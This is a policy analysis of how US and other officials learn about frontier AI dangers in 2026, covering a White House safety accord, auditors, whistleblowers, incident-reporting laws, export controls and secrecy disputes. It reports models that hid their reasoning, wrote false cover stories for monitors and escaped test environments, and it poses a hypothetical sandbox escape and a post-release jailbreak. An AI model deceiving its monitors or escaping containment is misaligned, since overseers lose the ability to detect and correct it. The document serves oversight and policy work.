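On 29 September 2026, two days before the dismissals became public, six companies agreed to let outsiders check their safety controls. Company executives and President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, did not sign.

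According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
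3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

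The accord creates no legal duty to keep these promises. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

The companies are to hire the auditors, so presumably they will also choose and pay them. Published accounts of the accord mention no list of approved firms and no test of an auditor's competence. METR has a policy of refusing developers' money, so companies would find it hard to hire, though it might do the work unpaid. Otherwise, companies will probably turn to security or accounting firms that hope for repeat business.

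The auditor's report goes to the board. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that directors would review the reports independently, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). None of the accounts mentions sending the government a copy. An auditor could therefore find that a company had lost control of a model and fulfill its role by telling the directors, without any government official learning of it. The task force could ask to see the report, and a company might find that request hard to refuse, but officials would first have to know there was something to ask about.

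Companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but US law adds safeguards when the company is listed. A board committee must hire the auditor, so that managers cannot pick a lenient one, and a federal oversight body inspects the audit firms. If an auditor reports a serious illegal act and the board does not deal with it, the board or the auditor must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar rule for AI auditors would give officials a source inside each company without sending them every routine report.

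The accord could still improve what companies know about themselves. It covers models in training, before they would normally reach the federal review of new models, and it lists unintended hacking as a risk to prevent. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, has proposed to require independent audits through his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

### What officials learn from the press

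Blumenthal (2026) relied heavily on public sources when he wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman on 9 September with questions about the company's agents. He cited the *New York Times* on the limits on METR's investigation and outside researchers on the hijacked German wiki. He also quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list of all such incidents. He cited a public post by Korbak on Astra being harder to monitor, three weeks before news of Korbak's dismissal.

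Employees can speak openly about AI risks in general. In July, 1,224 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter arguing that governments and industry may need the option to buy time as AI research becomes automated. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. But employees who tell reporters something specific about an unreleased model usually ask not to be named.

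In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, and some thought the companies should stop training new models.

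OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Neither company disputed the main claim in the replies Mills quoted.

The number of sources makes the report fairly good evidence that the fear is widespread. Public evidence also supports the claim that the unreleased models are far more powerful, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The report is much weaker evidence about any particular model. It does not identify the models that resisted control, describe the tests or give a failure rate, so an official could not judge from it whether a power grid or a bank was in danger. But it would give an official good reason to ask both companies for the test records.

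The employees who spoke to Axios took a legal risk that they could have reduced. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to a reporter. An employee in California whose job is to assess these risks could instead give the same information, with the test records, to the state attorney general or a federal agency. SB 53 would protect her if she reasonably believed the danger was specific, substantial and catastrophic in scale.

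## How the channels compare

Officials can learn of the same danger from an employee with test records, an investor who calls them or a lawyer who files a form, but these warnings give them different means to act. The table compares the nine cases by what officials received at the time.

| Case | Speed | Trigger | What officials received | Could they check it? | Who else heard | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
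| Testing agreements | Usually before release | A planned release | The model, often without its safeguards | Yes, with their own tests | Other agencies; the public in Britain | Test records, mostly unpublished in the US |
| Mythos Preview briefings | Before launch; exact dates unknown | A planned launch | A private account of the model's abilities | Barely, at first | The largest banks | Press accounts |
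| Amazon's warning | Two days after release | An investor's tests | A spoken account, then a research paper | Partly; the NSA reportedly reviewed the paper | Anthropic, from Amazon | The export-control letter; no public log of calls |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | A hacking score above a secret threshold | The model | Yes, with their own tests | Selected partners | No public results |
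| Hugging Face breach | Within five days of the first intrusion | The victim's alarm | A report of an attack by an unknown agent | Only against the victim's logs | The public, by 16 July | Detailed public reports, weeks later |
| State laws | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Death, injury, catastrophe or some kinds of deception | A date and a short statement | Hardly | Other agencies, if the state shares it | A filed report, closed to the public in California |
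| EU AI Act | At release; 2 to 15 days after an incident | A release, serious harm or a serious breach | A long report; later, a root cause | Yes, by demanding documents or testing the model | Few people outside the AI Office | A filed, confidential report |
| Cryptography findings | Before publication | A research result | Not public; some outside experts saw the lattice results | Yes, if they had the mathematics | Selected experts and companies | Full papers on the lattice results only |
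| Employees, evaluators, auditors | Unpredictable | A source's own judgement or a company's invitation | Anything from a remark to a full investigation | Only if test records come with it | Often journalists or the company's board | Articles and evaluators' reports |

Officials' ability to check a warning depends mostly on access to the model arranged beforehand, and less on legal force. CAISI gets whole models under voluntary agreements, while California's emergency office gets reports of a few sentences, even though a binding law requires them. The EU requires reports and also has the power to test models.

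Most of the channels apply either when a developer plans a release or after something has gone badly wrong. Much of what happened in 2026 met neither condition. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 incidents, most involving models under training or evaluation. Nearly all appeared to fall outside SB 53's definition, though the paper leaves the final answer to a separate legal analysis.

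### A jailbreak two days after release

Suppose a developer puts a model on sale on a Monday. On Wednesday, a security consultant finds a jailbreak that makes the model produce working attacks, and she tells the developer. Nobody has used the jailbreak to harm anyone. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice but has made no special promises to the US government. The rules that apply to this invented case are real.

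| Who | When they would hear | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI or UK AISI | When the developer chose to tell them, or if their own testers found it | Whether it works, and whether other models do the same |
| White House or Treasury | On Wednesday, if someone telephoned; otherwise perhaps never | Nothing during the call |
| NSA | Not through the federal review, which comes before release | Whether it works, if the NSA still had the model |
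| Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse | Only of software flaws that someone found with the jailbreak | Whether each flaw is real |
| Cal OES | Probably never, since nobody is hurt and the model has not deceived its developer | Only the wording of a report, if a member of the public sent one |
| EU AI Office | In an update to the model report, normally within six months | The developer's records and the model itself |
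| Bank supervisors | From another agency or the news | Whether banks have repaired their own systems |

The AI Office would hear about the jailbreak sooner if it gave the developer reason to think the model's risks were no longer acceptable. Everyone else would hear about it only if someone decided to tell them.

In 2023, leading companies promised the White House that they would "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and "attempts to circumvent safeguards", according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). This covers the consultant's jailbreak but sets no deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 25% for its commitments to share information with other companies and governments. Even for an imminent threat of serious harm, xAI wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement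 if it decided this was warranted. Anthropic's promise of June 2026 is firmer, but it also leaves the decision to the company.

### A mishap before release

Suppose that on 1 March a research model escapes from its sandbox during a test and spends six hours copying files from a supplier's server. The developer does not plan to sell the model. Its staff find the logs on 10 March and repair the sandbox. The supplier has not noticed. This example is also invented, but the delay is realistic. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents.

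On 10 March, no official has a right to hear about the escape. NIST's description of CAISI's agreements covers evaluations and research but does not mention accidents. If the breach was serious and the EU's rules applied, the developer would have to report it to the AI Office by 15 March. But the AI Act probably doesn't cover a model that the developer built from scratch and never sold. California would require a report by 25 March, but only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

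The government's best chance to learn of the escape comes later in the spring, when a large developer's next summary of its internal risks is due at Cal OES. The summary might mention the escape, but Cal OES staff could not inspect the logs and have no express permission to pass the summary to the NSA. The federal review would not help, because the developer never submits the model. An outside auditor might find the escape and tell the company's board. If the supplier discovered the theft, it could go to the police, as Hugging Face did.

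*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends regular reports on all internally used models, regardless of release schedule, with confidential details for regulators. Such a report could not have prevented the hypothetical escape, but officials could have asked about it before the next test. Arnold and Llerena add an argument, made by METR and other evaluators, that a regular timetable removes the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch.

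### Where to set the threshold

A law that made the escape reportable would also bring in reports of many harmless events. As an invented example, suppose developers record 1,000 safety events in a year, and ten of them are signs of a real danger. The office that receives the reports can investigate 100 a year.

| Developers must report | Reports | Dangers reported | Dangers missed | False alarms |
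|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only events that hurt someone | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Any escape from a test environment or serious failure of safeguards | 100 | 7 | 3 | 93 |
| Any broken rule | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 990 |

The second rule reveals six more dangers than the first but causes 92 more false alarms, about 15 for each additional danger. The second rule is better if missing one danger is worse than wasting 15 investigations, which is probably true when the danger is an attack on a bank or a power grid.

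Under the third rule, the office would have reports of all ten dangers. But if it chose 100 reports at random, it would investigate only one of the ten on average, no better than under the first rule. If a short standard form let staff quickly pick 100 reports that included nine of the dangers, the third rule would become the best of the three. So the right threshold depends on both how well the office can sort reports and how many investigators it has.

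Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten real incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents called for a full response, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The researchers also compared their criteria with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and identified several ways such laws can miss dangers.

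Reporting rules that wait for confirmed harm can miss serious incidents. A developer may see its model help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next, while the people who could see the harm don't know the model was involved. Judging incidents one at a time can also understate the harm. At the peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might be rated a moderate harm, but together they were severe.

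Gomez and colleagues chose the test incidents themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might classify them differently. Their study is good evidence that the gaps exist, because anyone can find them in the text of the laws, but it cannot show how often real dangers fall outside those laws.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, and disagreement about whether a report should explain an incident or only flag it for investigation. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That finding supports a recommendation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) to collect reports from users as well as developers.

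*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that one system may draw more reports than another because it is more harmful or because it is more widely used, and that analysts can't tell which unless they know how much people use each. For that reason, Lemieux and Abouzeid valued UK AISI's account of its July incident, which gave the total number of test runs as well as the number that went wrong.

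Countries without a frontier developer have even less information, and their governments depend heavily on what companies or allied agencies decide to share. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions studied required a developer to evaluate its model.

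### Aviation: a recipient that cannot punish

American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, started a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said reports could not go to the regulator and proposed NASA instead.

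The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes (NASA (2016)). A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can also avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days, if they have a clean record for the previous five years. By September 2017, the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 234 reports (NASA (2017)). A reporting system can therefore be useful even if most reports lead to no warning.

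AI reporting could borrow the practice of sending reports to a body separate from the regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that operators tend to suppress incident reports, or regulators tend to politicise them, unless operators, regulators and investigators are independent of each other. CAISI would be an awkward recipient at present because some of its staff report to the White House, which also takes part in decisions to restrict models. UK AISI would fit better because it tests models but does not regulate them.

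Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a description of a model's behaviour might identify the company. A waiver would also protect people less. The FAA can waive its own penalties for pilots, whereas an AI researcher is more likely to fear being fired or sued by an employer. Useful protection would therefore have to bind the employer as well as the government.

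### Banks: a telephone call that the law requires

US banks must notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer incident, such as one that disrupts services to many customers. A telephone call or email is enough, and the rule sets no standard form. The regulator gets an early warning without waiting for the bank to work out the cause.

A similar rule for AI could require a developer to call CAISI within 36 hours of discovering that a model had escaped or that a jailbreak had exposed dangerous abilities. But CAISI, unlike bank regulators, has no power to send examiners to follow up the call. The trigger would also have to change, because a model can be dangerous without disrupting the developer's service.

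Financial firms in the EU report in stages under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The first notice is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one a month after that. The EU's Code of Practice for AI already uses stages, but with longer deadlines. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines between 24 hours and 15 days for AI incidents, depending on severity.

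Gomez and colleagues note that DORA also requires firms to group incidents with the same root cause. A similar rule would help with AI. OpenAI, for example, might have had to assess its agents' escapes in May, June and July together instead of treating each as a separate fault. DORA's numerical thresholds, which include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 of losses, would be less useful because a newly discovered jailbreak meets none of them.

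### Critical infrastructure: a duty that has not started

The United States has already tried relying on voluntary reports of cyberattacks. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after attacks such as those on the software company SolarWinds and the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline. Congress wanted a clearer picture than voluntary cooperation had given the government, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Companies would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

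Four years later, the duty has not taken effect. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still awaiting approval on 10 November (Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Many companies had asked for a narrower rule that fitted better with other reporting laws. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into this (Federal News Network (2026), in *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*).

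CIRCIA would be most useful for learning about AI risks as a source of reports from victims. A power company that suffered an attack would have to report it even if, like Hugging Face at first, it did not know who was responsible. CISA could then look for similar attacks elsewhere. But a jailbreak that nobody has used is not a cyber incident at any company, and a model that escapes without damaging anything might not count as one either.

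### What each kind of report does better

The history of CIRCIA supports both sides of the argument about informal warnings. Congress decided that voluntary reports were not enough, but the mandatory system it created has produced no compulsory reports from companies in four years. In April 2026, by contrast, the Treasury secretary gathered the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced its model.

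Informal warnings can also be more candid. An executive can mention a half-formed worry by phone without deciding whether it meets a legal definition. A company that risks a fine for an inaccurate report will probably ask its lawyers first, and may then share less. Andy Jassy's wider worry about every developer's models would have had no obvious place on an incident form.

But officials find it hard to combine such conversations, because each official remembers them differently. CISA's new reporting form, released in November, uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' behaviour so that analysts can link incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. A filed report also remains available after the people involved have changed jobs. And a formal duty to report makes it harder for a company to tell only friendly officials.

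How candidly companies share information informally also depends partly on the 2015 law that protects them when they share cyber threat information but does not require them to report incidents. In November, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew the law for ten years and cited AI threats as a reason to act quickly (Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

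*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a permanent centre where frontier developers, data centre operators and security agencies would exchange warnings. It criticises the centre in the federal AI Action Plan for serving the infrastructure companies that use AI and leaving out the developers. A centre that included developers could alert them to a jailbreak reported by one company before attackers tried it on the others. It would still depend on companies being willing to share warnings.

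Informal warnings and formal reports work better together. A developer could call within 36 hours, send a short standard form a few days later and explain the cause after a month. The call would give officials time to act, and the form would let them compare the incident with others. If several forms described the same weakness, officials would know which other developers to call. Officials would also need to log the calls. Callers may speak less freely if they know everything is being written down, so the log could be limited to the time, the names and the subject.

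## Who can be held to account

In 2026, US officials acting on private warnings summoned banks, took models off the market and decided which customers could have a new model first. The companies and customers affected often could not find out who had told officials what. US law regulates lobbying, advisory groups, government records, export orders and share trading, but a single phone call to an official can fall outside most of these rules.

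### Warnings from investors and rivals

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies to report every three months what they spend on lobbying and which agencies their lobbyists contacted. They don't have to name the officials or describe the conversations. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying, which few chief executives do. Amazon therefore probably had no duty to disclose Andy Jassy's calls about Fable 5. The act also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, which could cover the report Amazon sent that night if officials had asked for it.

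Ethics law mostly applies to the person who hears the warning. For example, an official who owns shares in Anthropic generally has to stay out of decisions about its models. The person giving the warning has fewer duties. Knowingly giving a federal official false information about something important is a crime, even by telephone, but Jassy did not have to mention that Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that some AI developers made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

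People with an interest in the outcome often know the most, and they can be right. In 2016, the security firm MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, which bet against St. Jude's shares and then published them. In January 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that the devices had security flaws. Officials had good reason to check a warning from people who stood to profit from it, but they would have been wrong to ignore it on those grounds.

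Part-time advisers can work for the government for up to 130 days a year as "special government employees" and keep a private job. Without a waiver, they commit a crime if they knowingly take part in a specific matter that would affect their own finances or their private employer's. An order against one developer is clearly a specific matter, while broad economic policy is not. Many part-time advisers disclose their finances only in confidence. Advisory committee members who represent an industry are not government employees, so this criminal ban does not apply to them.

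David Sacks, a venture capitalist, left his post as the White House's AI czar in March 2026, according to the Brennan Center. It cites media reports that he was still instrumental in delaying Executive Order 14409 in May, and that he dropped his opposition after officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30. In June, Herrera and Nolan still described him as serving in an advisory role. The conflict-of-interest rules applied to him if he held a formal post, but not if he was a private citizen whom the president consulted.

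Stricter rules would limit the government's access to expertise, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or invest in them. Waivers let the government use these people's knowledge, and the public can ask to see a waiver.

### Calls and meetings that leave no record

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that officials set up or use to get advice. Such a group needs a charter, a balanced membership, minutes and meetings that are normally open to the public, though it can close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets. The act does not cover a single adviser, and the government's rules also exempt groups that meet only to exchange facts or in which each person gives an individual opinion. The act therefore did not cover Jassy's calls, and it most likely did not cover the Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs,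 who went to hear a warning.

The companies that discussed the framework for reviewing new models are a closer case. The executive order told officials to design it "with AI developers", and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order mentions no other group. The act might apply if officials asked the companies for joint recommendations, but it would not if they asked each company separately what it thought of a draft.

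The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, and its regulations extend this to substantive decisions and commitments that officials make orally. The Commerce Department should have a record of why it restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June. But a warning is neither a decision nor a commitment, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent arguably did not have to write down what Jassy had told him the day before. If nobody made a note, a request under the Freedom of Information Act won't produce one, because the act covers only documents that exist. Other rules apply to the president's closest advisers, whose papers the public normally cannot request until five years after he leaves office.

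The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information makes some contacts even harder to trace. Some agencies have rules about private conversations with decision-makers, but those rules do not apply when a company gives the government technical details of a cyber threat under that law.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how officials record the changes they tell a developer to make to a model (Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026)). Their question covered informal requests backed by the prospect of export controls.

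Officials have good reason to keep technical details out of their records, since a note that describes an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker who stole it. A Treasury secretary who had to summarise every call would also produce many notes of little use. But neither concern explains why officials should not record that a call took place.

### Contesting the June directive

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send such a letter without publishing it or consulting anyone. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of computer chips to China, but never to impose such a broad restriction.

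A company can usually challenge a federal decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court can overturn the decision if it is arbitrary or lacks evidence. But Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from such review. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The first argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company because the company had not shown that officials had clearly overstepped the law. So a court would probably not have examined how serious the jailbreak was, which was the question Anthropic and the White House were arguing about.

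The department's legal basis could still be challenged. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who had called it "very shaky", told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers that were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those that users reach only through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two weaknesses in the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June:

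- The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia. But it restricted all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.
- Letting a foreigner inside the United States use a technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology to them. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

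The department has a better case than this suggests. Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered its authority "facially plausible". Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a working cyberattack written by a model might qualify. But the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it. The department's case was strongest for restricting access by foreign employees who could handle the weights and weakest for restricting ordinary users.

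Bullock also questioned whether the controls would survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as speech. The best-known case is *Bernstein*, in which an academic objected to needing an export licence for his encryption program. A district court agreed with him, but the case set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use it to write, but not its weights. The government could reply that it restricted Fable 5 because of what the model could do to a computer, regardless of what it might express.

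Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a system in which officials approve models before release, if it has procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required such safeguards for film censorship, including a quick decision and prompt court review. The June letter came without warning, under a statute that rules out ordinary court review. The free speech argument is therefore more convincing against how officials imposed the controls than against having any controls.

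Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued the government on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which let it argue that there was nothing left to decide. Anthropic negotiated instead and got its models back sooner than it would have through most lawsuits. But a settlement leaves the next developer unsure whether the department had the power to act.

### Secrecy and what Congress can demand

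On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the finished framework was unclassified but that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. The nonprofit Protect Democracy quotes the official in its *Complaint* (2026), which it filed on 1 September after four agencies failed to produce the documents it had requested. It had asked for the text of the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the terms for joining the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, and the legal authority for both programmes, but not for the classified benchmark or thresholds.

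The administration replied on 30 October that it was withholding everything it had found, 30 records with a total of 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records:

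- **The framework.** It is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited national security, the 2015 information-sharing law and the privacy of its internal discussions.
- **A draft of an executive order on AI security.** This is also seven pages long and dated 24 May. The government gave it as the record of its legal authority.
- **28 messages to AI developers.** These date from 25 June to 17 September and identify trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a model. The government cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality.

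The first claim is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because FOIA's national security exemption covers only classified information. The official may have been wrong, or the administration may have classified the framework later, which its rules allow under stricter conditions. The exemption for internal discussions generally protects debate before a decision, not the finished policy. A privilege also protects the president's communications, but in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely. A judge can read the framework privately before deciding, though courts usually defer to officials about harm to national security.

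The first message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. The index does not name the developers, but it describes partners whom officials had "cleared" and whose names came from confidential customer lists. This supports Sam Altman's reported statement to staff that the government was approving customers one by one. The last message shows that officials were still clearing partners six weeks after they had finished the framework.

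The government's case for secrecy is strongest for these names. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, a company can usually keep commercial information confidential by showing that it normally treats that information as private, and a customer list easily meets that test. Spies could also use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to work out where to look for it. Neither argument justifies withholding the criteria for choosing partners.

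FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress, and a committee can subpoena documents that the public cannot get. But a subpoena normally needs the support of the committee's chair or majority, and most of the lawmakers who complained in 2026 were Democrats in the minority. They could only ask:

- On 8 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren requested a hearing with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee (2026)).
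- The five senators who wrote on 3 August wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a secret annex if necessary. They asked which officials decide on restrictions, under what legal authority, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger.
- In October, two Democratic senators asked how far the industry had influenced the framework (Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

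The administration's clearest answer so far is its refusal in the lawsuit. The day after the August letter, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the framework's details.

Minority lawmakers can also turn to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It gives requests from a committee's most senior minority member the same priority as those from the chair. It can demand agency records and sue for them, but the president can block access to some intelligence material and internal deliberations. The GAO would probably find it easier to learn how the Treasury and the Commerce Department run their parts of the review than how the NSA tests models.

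Congress already oversees spy agencies in secret, as defenders of secrecy can point out. The intelligence committees have a legal right to be kept informed of intelligence activities, and Senator Mark Warner, who signed the August letter, had already heard privately from the NSA's director about Mythos. Such briefings let a few lawmakers check what officials are doing, but developers can't learn the rules from them, and members who learn of a problem this way may be unable to discuss it publicly.

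### Who hears first

No law requires the Treasury to warn every bank at the same time. Some of the largest banks heard about Mythos Preview from Bessent on 7 April, while smaller banks had to rely on Anthropic's announcement and the news. Some developers also knew more than others about the review framework. The coalition that asked for its release in September warned that sharing the rules with only the largest companies could entrench those companies' models (ARI (2026)). The law firm A&O Shearman, quoted by Just Security, advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

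Unequal knowledge also matters to investors, especially since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. A listed company in the United States does not have to publish every important fact at once, but several rules now limit what Anthropic can say privately and when it can stay silent:

- **Selective disclosure.** If Anthropic tells brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade something important about itself, it must also tell the public. Government officials are not on this list, so Anthropic can still brief the Treasury or CAISI in private. It can brief a bank that agrees to keep the information confidential.
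- **Insider trading.** Anthropic's staff may not trade on important information that the public lacks, and nor may outsiders who receive it in confidence. A 2012 law makes clear that this applies to members of Congress and federal officials too.
- **Cyber incidents.** Under rules adopted in 2023, a company must disclose a serious incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The attorney general can delay this to protect national security. The rule concerns the company's own systems and data, so it could cover a theft of model weights but probably not a new jailbreak.
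- **Misleading statements.** Anthropic must describe its main risks to investors. It could be liable if it described a danger as hypothetical when it had already happened.

The events of 12 June would have been much more complicated if Anthropic had been publicly traded. Anthropic says the government first called three hours before the stock market closed. The executives and officials on the calls could not lawfully have traded the company's shares, and stock exchange rules might have required Anthropic to announce the news or request a trading halt. It is less clear whether Amazon could have traded. Investors can generally trade on what they learn by testing a product that anyone can buy, but Amazon also had confidential dealings with Anthropic and was talking to the government.

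Coordinated disclosure depends on telling some companies first, and the rules for investors allow this through confidential briefings. But coordinated disclosure justifies early notice only for companies that can use the warning to protect someone, and only until they have had time to act.

### Possible remedies and their costs

Officials could publish a log of the warnings they receive from companies, noting each company's financial interest in the outcome. For most pending rules, companies that privately lobby the US telecommunications regulator must already file a public summary, usually within two business days, and European commissioners publish their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks. If the Treasury had published such a log in June, Anthropic could have seen who had called and answered the claims. But a company might hesitate to report a partner's product if the partner would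 read about it two days later. Waiting a few months to publish the log would reduce that problem, but the log would then come too late to help the company under suspicion.

Written reasons would help that company sooner. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat it saw, the steps that would remove it and whether other models had the same weakness. Anthropic would then have known whether Amazon's research was the basis for the controls. Writing reasons takes time and the evidence may be secret, so officials could act first and explain within a few days, giving the classified part only to company staff with security clearances.

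The government could also publish its review decisions after a delay, to keep unrepaired flaws and companies' launch plans secret in the meantime. But Protect Democracy argues that such information loses its value within weeks because developers release new models so often. Publishing the rules after a short delay and individual cases after a longer one would partly address this objection.

The most ambitious remedy is a law that sets standards for restricting a model and provides for notice, deadlines and a right of appeal. The five senators, Rozenshtein and the Brennan Center all want Congress to act. Anthropic's Dario Amodei does too, in principle. Shortly before the June directive, he wrote that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, with protection against political favouritism.

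A law would take time to pass and could soon be out of date. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, and a Just Security article warns that making the present review compulsory would only entrench the leading companies. Court hearings could also delay officials in an emergency. Congress could reduce this risk by letting officials block a model immediately for two weeks and requiring a judge's approval to continue. Under that limit, officials would have had to justify the June controls in court by 26 June, the day they began lifting the controls.
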